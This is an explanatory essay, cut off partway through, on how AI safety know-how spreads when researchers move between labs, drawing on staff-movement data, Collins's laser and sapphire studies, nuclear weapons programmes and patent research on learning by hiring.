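# Movement of researchers between AI labs and the transfer of safety know-how

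## Know-how, how it travels and how many researchers move

AI safety researchers find out whether an AI model will behave as its makers intend, and change the model when it does not. Much of this work goes on inside a handful of companies, and researchers often move between rival companies, start-ups, non-profit testing groups and government institutes. When a researcher moves, how much of their skill goes with them, and how much would the new employer have picked up anyway from papers, shared code and conversation? The answer matters most to anyone staffing a new safety institution, because experienced people from the companies are expensive and may be slow to criticise former colleagues. If the literature is good enough, the institution can train its own staff instead.

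Three kinds of organisation employ most of these researchers. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its safety staff train models to refuse dangerous requests, try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings (a field called interpretability), and run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as aid a cyberattack. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, run similar tests from outside the labs, often on models that a lab has given them access to. Government institutes test models and advise ministers and officials. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American counterpart is CAISSI, previously called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. Evaluators and institutes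 do not train frontier models, so their staff have little experience with very large training runs unless they gained it in a previous job.

### What a paper leaves out

Suppose a lab publishes a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In the paper, the lab asks people to choose between pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. An engineer at another company follows the method exactly, and the score rises for two days, as expected.

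The engineer cannot learn from the paper how to tell that the run is going wrong. The score may be climbing because the answers are improving, or because the scoring model rates long answers highly and the main model is now producing padding. Somebody who has done this twenty times reads a few dozen sample answers every hour, notices that they are getting longer and less informative, and stops the run on the first afternoon, while a newcomer finds out only at the end, after the computing budget has been spent.

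An experienced engineer has know-how, the practical ability to do a piece of work well, as distinct from knowing facts about it. Codified knowledge is recorded in papers, code, manuals or datasets that others can use without meeting the author. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder has not written down, or cannot fully write down, such as the ability to recognize a bad sample.

Know-how can be tacit because nobody has written it down or because it can't be taught in writing, and the difference matters in practice. If an engineer just never wrote a checklist of warning signs, an afternoon's work fixes the problem without any hiring. If the skill takes months of practice beside someone who already has it, a document won't be enough. Outsiders can't easily tell which case they are looking at. Tacit knowledge is also different from secret knowledge. A lab's private training code is secret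 but codified, so any colleague with access can use it, but a researcher who leaves has no right to take a copy.

Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* gives a similar account, though of star researchers in general and not of safety staff. It reports that the most coveted recruits bring judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other sought-after scientists. Only the judgment and experience are know-how, because a recruit who persuades friends to follow may change a team without teaching anyone anything.

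Economists use the term knowledge spillover for a benefit that one organisation gets from knowledge that another paid to produce. An engineer benefits in this way by following a rival's paper, as does a company that hires someone who worked on twenty training runs paid for by another organisation. The company may lose that benefit when the recruit leaves. In learning by hiring, the recruit's new colleagues take up what the recruit knows, so the company still has the knowledge afterwards.

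### Why knowledge leaks

The standard economic account of such leakage goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow described information as hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its worth before they have it and have no reason to pay once they do. Anyone who does buy it can reproduce it at little or no cost. Patents and similar legal rights help somewhat, but Arrow considered them "only a partial barrier" because it is enormously difficult to define one item of information sharply and distinguish it from others that sound similar. Using information in production also reveals part of it, and staff spread it when they change jobs: "Mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information." An AI lab can forbid a departing researcher to take files, but it will have a harder time stopping the researcher from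 using the knowledge that a certain approach failed three times.

In Arrow's view, this leakage weakens the incentive to produce new information but helps distribute the information that already exists. The second effect ought to matter more than usual for safety work, because the public gains when every lab can do that work well, regardless of which lab paid to develop the know-how.

But Arrow considered the leak an advantage on the condition that passing the information on costs nothing. That is roughly true of a fact, which a new recruit can tell a colleague over lunch, but not of the engineer's ability to spot a bad sample. So the 1962 remark does not settle how well know-how travels with staff. Decades later, Audretsch and Keilbach's *The Mobility of Economic Agents as Conduits of Knowledge Spillovers* still called understanding of the link between mobility and spillovers "virtually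 non-existent", although economists who follow inventors through patent records have measured some of it.

### The channels

Safety know-how, or at least knowledge about safety, can get from one organisation to another in six main ways.

- Papers reach everyone at once, including people whom no lab would hire. They tend to omit failed attempts, and labs hold some results back; DeepMind, for one, has tightened its rules on publication.
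- Code, with the datasets and test suites that go with it, includes details that authors leave out of a paper, because a program will not run without them.
- In joint projects, staff of two organisations work on the same problem or test each other's work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's public models, an exercise that *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents as a demonstration that rival labs can cooperate. The same paper's list of options includes reports of incidents and near-misses, pooled computing power and common technical standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a safety standards body of their own, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.
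- Visits let a researcher spend days or weeks watching how another team works, and ask the questions that the paper did not answer.
- A secondment is a temporary loan of an employee to another organisation, with a right to return. What the employee learns there comes home too.
- Finally, a researcher can change employer.

Papers and code can pass on knowledge without personal contact. The more safety work depends on tacit knowledge, the harder it should be for a well-read team with no recruits from the labs to match teams that have had such contact. A change of employer, unlike the other channels, deprives the organisation that the researcher leaves (the source) of that person. The same move can therefore build up safety work at the new employer (the destination) and severely weaken it at the old one.

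### The size of the traffic

The best recent figures on how many people move come from Zeki Data, a British data company, which gave its analysis to *Fortune*. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at 10 companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. Zeki compared the number of people who joined each lab with the number who left.

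| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Period | Yearly growth of research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 12 | second quarter of 2023 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not given |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |

Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and the other 40% elsewhere. An earlier count by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). SignalFire also found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over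 the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

So many researchers move between direct rivals, and many of those moves are to Anthropic. But the ratios do not measure how much know-how changes hands, because they depend heavily on how fast a lab is growing. Suppose two labs of 1,000 researchers each lose 100 people in a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 2,200. Their ratios of hires to departures are 2 to 1 and 22 to 1, yet the same number of people has left each lab with knowledge of its methods. The ratios also do not separate recruits from rival labs, who may bring a rival's methods, from recruits straight out of university, who cannot.

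The data also has narrower problems. DeepMind's latest ratio covers a quarter that had not finished when Zeki compiled its data, while the other labs' ratios cover all of 2025. Zeki's total may be too low because public information misses people who keep no record of their jobs online or elsewhere in public. All 10 organisations are companies, so a researcher who left a lab for UK AISI would be counted, at most, as a departure.

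Academic studies of these flows are broader but less focused on frontier labs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to map moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, identifying AI jobs by keywords in their titles and descriptions. The 10% of firms that received the most AI staff took 73% of all arrivals in 2022, up from about 56% in 2010. A one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's centrality in this network was associated with a market value about 2.3% higher the following year, after controlling for workforce size. This could be because recruits bring know-how with them or because good people join firms whose prospects are improving. The records contain jobs and dates but no information about what people taught each other.

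A smaller map by Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, covers the frontier labs themselves. It connects about 60 named people, most of them leaders, to around 40 organisations, with OpenAI at the centre. Fletcher and Khan call this movement "a mechanism of knowledge transfer". They may well be right, but a line on their graph stands for a job, a collaboration or an investment, so it shows only that someone had the opportunity to pass something on.

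### Safety researchers specifically

None of these figures is about safety staff. Zeki sorted people by specialism, and Nolan gives results for language models, computer vision, robotics and machine learning for science, but none for safety. No published count of moves by safety researchers alone seems to exist.

The evidence on how many researchers move is fragmentary. A former OpenAI researcher told *Fortune* that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) had left by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That is one person's count of departures from one company. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave a rough estimate of the whole group's size, writing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic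 flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous digest of the column, puts the number at roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The total deserves little weight because it is unclear what counted as safety work, and about 200 of these staff were at OpenAI but only two or three at xAI.

The figure of 373 is useful even as an order of magnitude. It is less than 2% of the 20,900 people whom Zeki followed, so every safety researcher at the four labs could change employer in the same year and the company-wide ratios might hardly move.

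A better count would start from lists of names. Zeki did this for the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and found that 13 of the paper's 29 named authors had since left the company. Anyone could do the same with the author list of a safety paper, but the count would not show what know-how people took with them.

### Four questions to ask of a move

If a researcher moves to another lab and that lab publishes good work in the researcher's field a year later, the move may have led to the work. Or the lab may have already decided to enter the field and hired the researcher for that reason, in which case the work might have appeared without that researcher, only later or a little worse. Four questions help distinguish these explanations.

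1. What was already in writing before the move? If the method, the code and the data were public, the recruit can have added only what they left out. The dates need care, since a paper sometimes appears months after its authors have changed jobs.

2. What did the destination do before and after? A lab that had a team and published results in the field before the recruit came was not starting from nothing. A sudden change after the arrival is better evidence, but it is still weak by itself, because labs often hire, buy computing power and change their priorities all at once.

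3. Did others get there without hiring? This is the nearest thing to a control group. If a university team or a rival with no recruits from the source reached the same result at about the same time, then papers and code were enough for a capable reader. If several good teams tried and failed until somebody who had done the work joined them, tacit knowledge is the likely explanation. Failed attempts seldom reach print, unfortunately, so this evidence leans towards the view that reading is enough.

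4. Did new colleagues learn, or did the recruit do the work? A lab can get excellent results from a recruit who works alone and teaches nobody. Papers in the same line by colleagues, without the recruit's name on them, are a fair sign that learning by hiring took place. The best evidence comes when the recruit leaves again, and the work either carries on or stops.

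## Two laboratory techniques that spread by personal contact

Counting failed attempts to copy somebody else's work requires visiting laboratories and asking. The sociologist Harry Collins did this in the early 1970s with physicists trying to build a new kind of laser, and again in the late 1990s with physicists trying to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals. In both cases, capable teams failed when working from the publications and succeeded after spending time with somebody who had already done the work.

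### The TEA laser

A gas laser needs an electric discharge that spreads evenly through the gas. Near atmospheric pressure, the current tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning, and the laser does not work. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it had solved the problem by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. The device became known as the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

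Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser by the summer of 1971 or were trying to. He also interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The British groups first read about the laser in the scientific news press, then in a journal article of June 1970, and later in preprints, internal reports and further publications. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded. The laboratories that did succeed had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent or received staff. After one visit, people often built a laser that failed, and then called or went back.

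They had been missing small details. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the large, heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that this lead was too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one too.

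The electrodes also caused trouble. One source laboratory handed out equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. A group that took this seriously could not make them. Another British laboratory had filed the shape roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that a conversation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

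These details are easy to write down, as in "Keep the lead short." The failures therefore show only that the people who had the skill did not know which details mattered or chose not to share them, not that the skill could not be put into words. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors succeeded, but never enough for a reader to do the same. Other scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which does not help a visitor who does not know what to ask. A much fuller article later included scale drawings and part numbers, but one American laboratory that set out to build a laser from it still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

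It also mattered whom people talked to. Two of the scientists Collins interviewed described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars of the laser but had never built one. Every laboratory that passed the technique on had a working laser of its own. This is probably because someone who has only the description can't tell why a laser doesn't work. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory could see that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, only because he had built such lasers himself. Two failed attempts are limited evidence, but they are a reason for caution if an institution plans to learn how to do the work by hiring someone who managed a project or wrote about it.

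### The sapphire measurement

The quality factor, or Q, of a material indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q because these would add less noise to the signal. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Western Australia tried to match this. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million before the summer of 1999.

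To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to watch the ringing fade. Mistakes nearly always lower the reading, because energy leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air. Repeated low readings in the West therefore could not refute the higher Russian ones. But Western physicists could not rule out that the Moscow group had better crystals, and some did not trust the Russian results.

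In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying it on 20 different suspensions and reached a reading of about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

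The Glasgow team believed him, although what he said sounds like an excuse, because they had watched him work and had seen his predictions come true at the bench. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on American sapphire, with no Russian present. This is good evidence that the team had learned the technique.

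The Russian results could also be replicated without personal contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had done so independently, using a tungsten wire support, though this was about two decades after the Russians first made the measurement.

### Concealed, unmentioned or impossible to say

Collins sorts the knowledge that passed between laboratories into five classes. They matter for staffing because they call for different remedies.

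Concealed knowledge is knowledge that people keep to themselves or that a journal has no room to print. The laser builders who answered only the questions they were asked concealed knowledge in this sense. An agreement to share, or a longer paper, would fix the problem.

Two of the classes cover things that nobody thought to mention. In "mismatched salience", the expert and the learner pay attention to different variables, so the expert does not think to explain and the learner does not know to ask. The Glasgow group pumped air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. Until the final measurement, Checkhov pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum, so he could try many more arrangements. He also hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate at the crystal's frequency and drain its energy. A diagram in the Russians' book showed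 a short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a simplified sketch.

"Unrecognized knowledge" is a habit whose importance the expert doesn't realise, and a visitor picks it up by imitation. Collins puts the choice of suspension material partly in this class. Glasgow had been using steel piano wire, and Checkhov brought fine Chinese silk. Once somebody notices that such a habit matters, researchers can describe it in their next paper.

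The other two classes are harder to deal with. "Ostensive knowledge" has to be shown or felt. The Russians wrote in their book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but words could not convey how much to use. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied him, found that only some of them had suitable skin, and began to record in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

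Collins's last class, "uncognized" knowledge, consists of abilities that people use without knowing how they do it, such as forming a grammatical sentence in their own language. People acquire these only by long immersion. Collins thought none of this knowledge passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared a broad scientific language. That helps to explain why a few weeks together were enough. A newcomer to experimental physics would presumably have needed much longer.

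The Glasgow team thought the main thing they had learned was patience. Earlier, they had been tempted to accept a value if several runs in a morning produced it. Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed such a result. Collins suggested that papers should report how many attempts a result first took and how many it still took, so that readers would know how long to persist. An editorial in Nature (2014) pointed to another partial remedy, a journal that requires scientists to film their techniques. A film could show how to grease the thread, but viewers could not ask questions.

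### Contact without a change of employer

Both studies show that contact with a practitioner mattered, but neither shows that anybody had to change jobs. The sapphire measurement took three visits of about a week each. Collins counted four of the 12 links through which the TEA laser spread as involving a longer stay, such as a visiting fellowship, a student placement or a period of work at the source laboratory. Those stays were more like secondments than visits, and he did not compare their results with those of shorter contacts.

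Earlier jobs did help people arrange visits, though. The defence laboratory that became Britain's main source of laser know-how was linked to one university through former colleagues who had published together at another government laboratory. A Scottish university learned from Americans who had taken their doctorates in the same group, under the same supervisor. The source also had to be willing to help. The defence laboratory was so far ahead that it lost nothing by helping, while the universities saw each other as competitors and shared little. A new safety institution may therefore be able to learn a great deal without recruiting from the labs, if someone there will let its staff visit and show them how the work is done.

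### A harder test: nuclear weapons

If contact is so important, countries without contact with experienced bomb designers should have struggled to build the bomb. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined this in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They began with the first bomb. An early plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, because the physics seemed well understood. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that nobody had foreseen. MacKenzie and Spinardi then compared later programmes.

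| Country | Start of programme | First test | Significant contact with experienced designers | Began by copying an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | no | no |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | no | yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | yes | yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | no | no |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | no | no |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, but it still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and it took slightly longer than the Americans had. This fits Collins's finding about written instructions.

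The British record fits less well. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took even longer, partly because these veterans had not worked on everything. For instance, they knew only a little about plutonium metallurgy, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold the molten metal. Britain also had fewer resources, and every country in the table had to produce its own nuclear material, so the dates are a poor measure of how hard the design work was.

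France and China built bombs without any experienced designers, which suggests that contact is not necessary. MacKenzie and Spinardi largely accept this. They describe the later programmes as having at least some features of independent re-invention, and claim only that a country without access to tacit knowledge has to recreate it, which takes considerable time and staff. The later programmes also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, which required no contact. A physicist made the same point to Collins about a different laser, saying "Once you know it will go you can do it."

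A safety institution can re-invent know-how instead of hiring people who have it, but this is slow. France had more than 750 people working on its bomb project in 1957, not counting those who produced plutonium. Few evaluators could spare that many people to rediscover what a lab's researchers already know.

### What carries over to software

By the late 1980s American weapons designers worked largely with computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, so their work resembles AI research more than greasing a thread does. Any designer with clearance could run the programs, but designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful. The programs only approximated what happened in an explosion, and somebody had to judge which results to trust. One designer tried to explain this judgment in a classified textbook and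 gave up.

Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to say that the skill could not be preserved in writing. But MacKenzie and Spinardi report that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists.

Software removes some of the obstacles that Collins described, because a complete release of code and data has no equivalent of the long lead on the bench. Readers who have only a paper are much closer to the position of the laser builders. Even complete code doesn't show users when to distrust a good result or how long to persist with a bad one, which is what the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov.

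Safety researchers may also struggle to tell whether they have mastered a technique, a problem the laser builders did not have. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so builders soon knew whether theirs worked. Collins told Physics Today that he could not repeat his study with the gravitational-wave detectors of the early 1970s, because physicists were still arguing about whether any of them worked. Similarly, when a capability evaluation finds nothing dangerous, the model may be harmless, or the testers may have failed to draw out what it can do. As with sapphire, clumsy work tends to produce low readings, so a team that has learned only from papers could get them for years without discovering that it lacks the know-how.

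The size of the project also matters. One or two people could know everything needed to build a TEA laser, and at £2,000 a laser they could afford to fail several times. A frontier training run is expensive and divides the work among many specialists. Much like the British veterans of Los Alamos, a researcher who leaves such a project knows some parts of the work first-hand and has only a rough idea of the rest.

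## Inventors who change firms

Economists who study thousands of job changes can't visit every laboratory and ask who learned what from whom, as Harry Collins did in a small field, so most of them use patents. A patent names its inventors and usually the company that owns it, so the records can show that an engineer who patented for one firm in 1985 was patenting for another by 1989. Each patent also cites the earlier patents that the invention builds on. If a firm cites an engineer's old patents more often after hiring the engineer, economists take this as a sign that the engineer brought knowledge to the firm.

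Patent citations are a rough sign of what inventors learned from earlier work. American law requires applicants to cite any relevant earlier work they know of, and patent examiners add citations to work the inventors may never have read. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, point to evidence that citations still match real borrowing quite well in large samples. They also warn against treating a citation as the channel through which the knowledge passed. For example, a doctoral student may cite a supervisor's papers after learning what is in them by working alongside the supervisor.

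### Early studies of hiring

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, compared regions in the semiconductor industry. Where engineers often moved between local firms, as in Silicon Valley, new patents drew more heavily on other patents from the same region. This fits the idea that engineers carry knowledge when they change jobs. But engineers who often change jobs within a small area probably also meet often, and Collins's laser builders learned a good deal from visits and telephone calls. A comparison of regions can't separate the knowledge engineers bring to new jobs from the knowledge they share through such contact.

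Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, followed the engineers themselves. They studied the patents of people who moved from American firms to foreign ones, and asked when the new employer was most likely to pick up knowledge from the old one. Three conditions helped:

- the new employer did not depend heavily on its own past inventions;
- the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew;
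- the engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies.

Firms gained more from recruits who took them into a new field than from those who strengthened what they already did. A new safety institution has no past inventions to be attached to, so this evidence suggests it should learn readily from the people it hires. But Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) argue in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* that a firm also needs considerable knowledge of its own to recognise and use what a newcomer brings. An institution that hired one expert to work among generalists might be open to new ideas but unable to use them.

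That paper follows 28 semiconductor engineers who patented first in the United States and later in South Korea or Taiwan. Neither country received an American semiconductor patent in 1983, but together they received 653 in 1997. The engineers' patents after moving built on their former employers' inventions. This shows that the engineers kept using what they knew, but not whether their colleagues took it up. The engineers filed only 82 patents after their moves, a small part of the two countries' total. Song and colleagues rely on case studies and interviews for the claim that such recruits played a significant role in the two countries' catching up.

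Rosenkopf and Almeida (2003) compared hiring with formal alliances between firms. As Oettl and Agrawal (2008) recount in *International labor mobility and knowledge flow externalities*, hiring firms gained better access to the recruit's own knowledge and to other knowledge from the recruit's former firm. The results for alliances were inconclusive. These findings are a reason to take hiring seriously as a channel for knowledge, but they don't show that joint projects fail to transfer it.

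### Firms recruit people whose ideas they already use

Suppose a company decides to start making memory chips. Its engineers read the important patents in the field, cite them in their own, and persuade the company to hire one of the inventors. A few years later, the company cites that inventor's old patents far more than similar patents by other people. The company was using the ideas before it made the job offer, but someone who looked only at the years after the hire would credit the hire.

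Most of the early studies were open to this mistake because they compared citations only after the move. Singh and Agrawal also included the years before it. They started with American patents that a single inventor had applied for between 1981 and 1990, and picked out 3,976 whose inventor moved to another firm three to ten years later. They matched each one with a control patent from a different firm, in the same technology class and with the same application year, whose inventor did not change firms for the next 12 years. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in each year.

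| Average citations per patent per year from the hiring firm | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | 0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | 0.0010 |
| Difference | 0.0089 | 0.0335 | 0.0246 |

The numbers are small because a firm seldom cites a given patent in a given year. A firm that hired the inventors of 100 such patents would have cited those patents about 1.4 times a year before the moves and four times a year afterwards.

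A comparison that used only the period after the move would find that hiring firms cited recruits' patents more than six times as often as the controls. But they already cited future recruits' patents nearly three times as often as the controls before hiring anybody. To remove this head start, Singh and Agrawal used a method that economists call difference-in-differences. With R for the recruits' patents and C for the controls, the effect of the move is

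(R after − R before) − (C after − C before) = 0.0256 − 0.0010 = 0.0246.

The first bracket is the rise in citations to the recruits' patents. The second is an estimate of how much those citations would have risen without the hire, because a firm turning towards a technology would also cite the controls more.

The percentage increase depends on the adjustments. The raw rise from 0.0140 to 0.0396 is 183%. Subtracting the small rise in the controls leaves 176%. Singh and Agrawal's main estimate is higher because it comes from a regression that compares each patent with its own earlier record and adjusts for the patent's age and the calendar year. That regression gives 0.0283 extra citations a year, which is about 202% of 0.0140. All three figures mean that the firm's use of the recruit's old ideas roughly tripled.

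The method assumes that citations to the two groups of patents would have followed parallel paths if nobody had moved. Citations to the recruits' patents had already begun to rise slightly in the two years before the move, which gave some reason to doubt this. Singh and Agrawal therefore repeated the analysis with stricter controls, also matching patents on earlier citations and the inventor's experience. The early rise disappeared, and the effect was 0.0296, almost the same as before. However, they could find such close matches for only 2,543 of the recruits' patents, and they had to drop the ones that hiring firms had cited most before the move.

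Even the stricter version can't rule out that a firm changed direction and hired the inventor in the same year, and would have used the ideas anyway, so Singh and Agrawal prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas.

### Who used the recruit's ideas

For anyone staffing a new institution, the most important result in *Recruiting for Ideas* is that most of the extra citations came from recruits and their co-inventors. In the strictly matched sample, about 46 of every 100 extra citations came from new patents on which the recruit was an inventor, 22 from people who had at some point shared a patent with the recruit, and only 32 from everyone else at the firm.

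Almost half of what looked like learning by hiring was thus recruits continuing their earlier work at the new firm. This share fell only slightly over time, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to fall quickly as colleagues caught up. Recruits accounted for about half of the extra use just after they arrived, and eight years later they still made more than a third of the citations to their old patents.

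A recruit in this position can bargain for pay worth a large part of the benefit, since nobody else at the firm can do the work as well. Eight years is also a long time for an AI lab, and some labs lose many of their recruits within two. A safety institution with similar turnover would lose many of its experts well before their colleagues could take over their work.

Colleagues may well have learned more than these figures suggest. If a recruit files a patent with five new colleagues, Singh and Agrawal count it as the recruit's own, although the five may have learned a great deal while working on it. The sample also leaves out anyone who never patented again after moving. Some of those people had probably stopped doing useful technical work, but others may have become managers whose job was to teach the rest of the firm. And the study tracks only the recruit's own inventions, so it would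 miss a colleague learning from the recruit how to set up an experiment or which approach had failed at the old firm.

A firm also shouldn't necessarily want everyone to learn what the recruit knows. Singh and Agrawal point out that explaining things takes time away from research, and they advise managers to step in only where staff share less than would be good for the firm. A safety institution has a stronger reason to step in than most firms, because it has to be able to repeat its tests after an expert leaves, and a result that only one person can reproduce is not much use to a regulator. It could, for example, put two less experienced people on each of the recruit's projects and have them run the next one themselves.

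### Moving alone or with a team

A recruit may also bring less skill than the new employer hoped, because some of what looked like individual skill depended on colleagues. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) tested this in *Can They Take It with Them?* by following star financial analysts who changed employers. Analysts who moved alone did worse than those who moved with members of their team. An employer willing to hire a whole team may also give it better support, which could explain part of the difference.

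Evidence from IBM supports this. In *Markets for Inventors*, Palomeras and Melero (2010) used patents to identify which IBM inventors left for other firms. Inventors whose work was of higher quality were more likely to leave, but those whose knowledge was most useful in combination with other inventors' knowledge were less likely to. Palomeras and Melero attribute the second result to the difficulty another employer would have in using that knowledge. They suggest that a firm could sometimes get the full value of one inventor's knowledge only by hiring the whole group.

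If inventors with portable knowledge are the ones who leave, the typical mover's knowledge transfers better than the typical employee's, and all studies of people who moved should be read with that in mind. Singh and Agrawal's tripling applies to people whom firms chose to hire, and the next candidate on a firm's list would presumably bring less.

A safety researcher from a large lab team may resemble the IBM inventors who stayed. Someone who designed tests for dangerous capabilities might have relied on an engineer who kept the test software running and on another who knew how the model had been trained. Hiring all three would keep that support in place, but their old lab would lose three people instead of one, and a group that arrives together can keep working as before without teaching its new colleagues.

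### What the old employer gets back

A firm that loses an inventor keeps some contact with the inventor's work. Oettl and Agrawal used American patents from 1980 to 2000 to follow inventors who moved to another country. Each departure was associated with a rise of about 4% in the old firm's citations to the new one. This estimate excludes citations to the inventor who moved, so the increase came from citations to the inventor's new colleagues. Other firms in the new country also benefited, citing the old firm roughly 4% more.

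Oettl and Agrawal attribute this to people staying in touch with former colleagues and passing on news of interesting work. They found that the effect was only about twice as strong when inventors moved between offices of the same multinational, even though the company could have told the offices to share what they knew. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, also found that semiconductor firms that lost staff became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired those staff.

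The gain is tiny. An inventor's old firm in Oettl and Agrawal's sample cited the new one about 1.3 times a year on average, so a 4% rise amounts to one extra citation every 20 years, which does not offset the loss of the inventor's daily work. Part of the rise may also have nothing to do with the move. For instance, a government subsidy for a new industry could lead local firms both to hire foreign inventors and to work on things that interested the inventors' old employers.

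In academic science, the old employer seems to keep more of a departing researcher's knowledge. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat studied leading medical scientists who moved between institutions. Scientists at the old location continued to cite the earlier papers of those who left about as often as before, while scientists at the new location cited them much more. However, patents at the old location drew less on their work after they left. Apparently, other scientists could get what they needed from the papers, but people developing practical applications depended more on having the author nearby. Safety work at a lab includes both research and practical application, so a lab may still be able to use a departed researcher's theory of why models deceive people even after the training method meant to prevent deception stops working.

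The old employer may also have paid less for the lost knowledge than it appears. Palomeras and Melero report that Moen (2005) found that scientists who choose a research-intensive career accept about 6% lower pay in their first year, so in effect they pay for some of their own training. This reduces the concern, raised by Kenneth Arrow, that leakage discourages firms from producing knowledge.

### Studies of AI workers

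Two recent studies look at AI staff directly, though neither separates safety researchers from other staff. Li and colleagues, who linked a central position in the network of AI job moves to a higher company value, also studied what happened after a firm became much more central. They matched each firm that rose unusually fast in centrality between 2013 and 2019 with a firm in the same industry that had a similar value and earlier position but never had such a rise.

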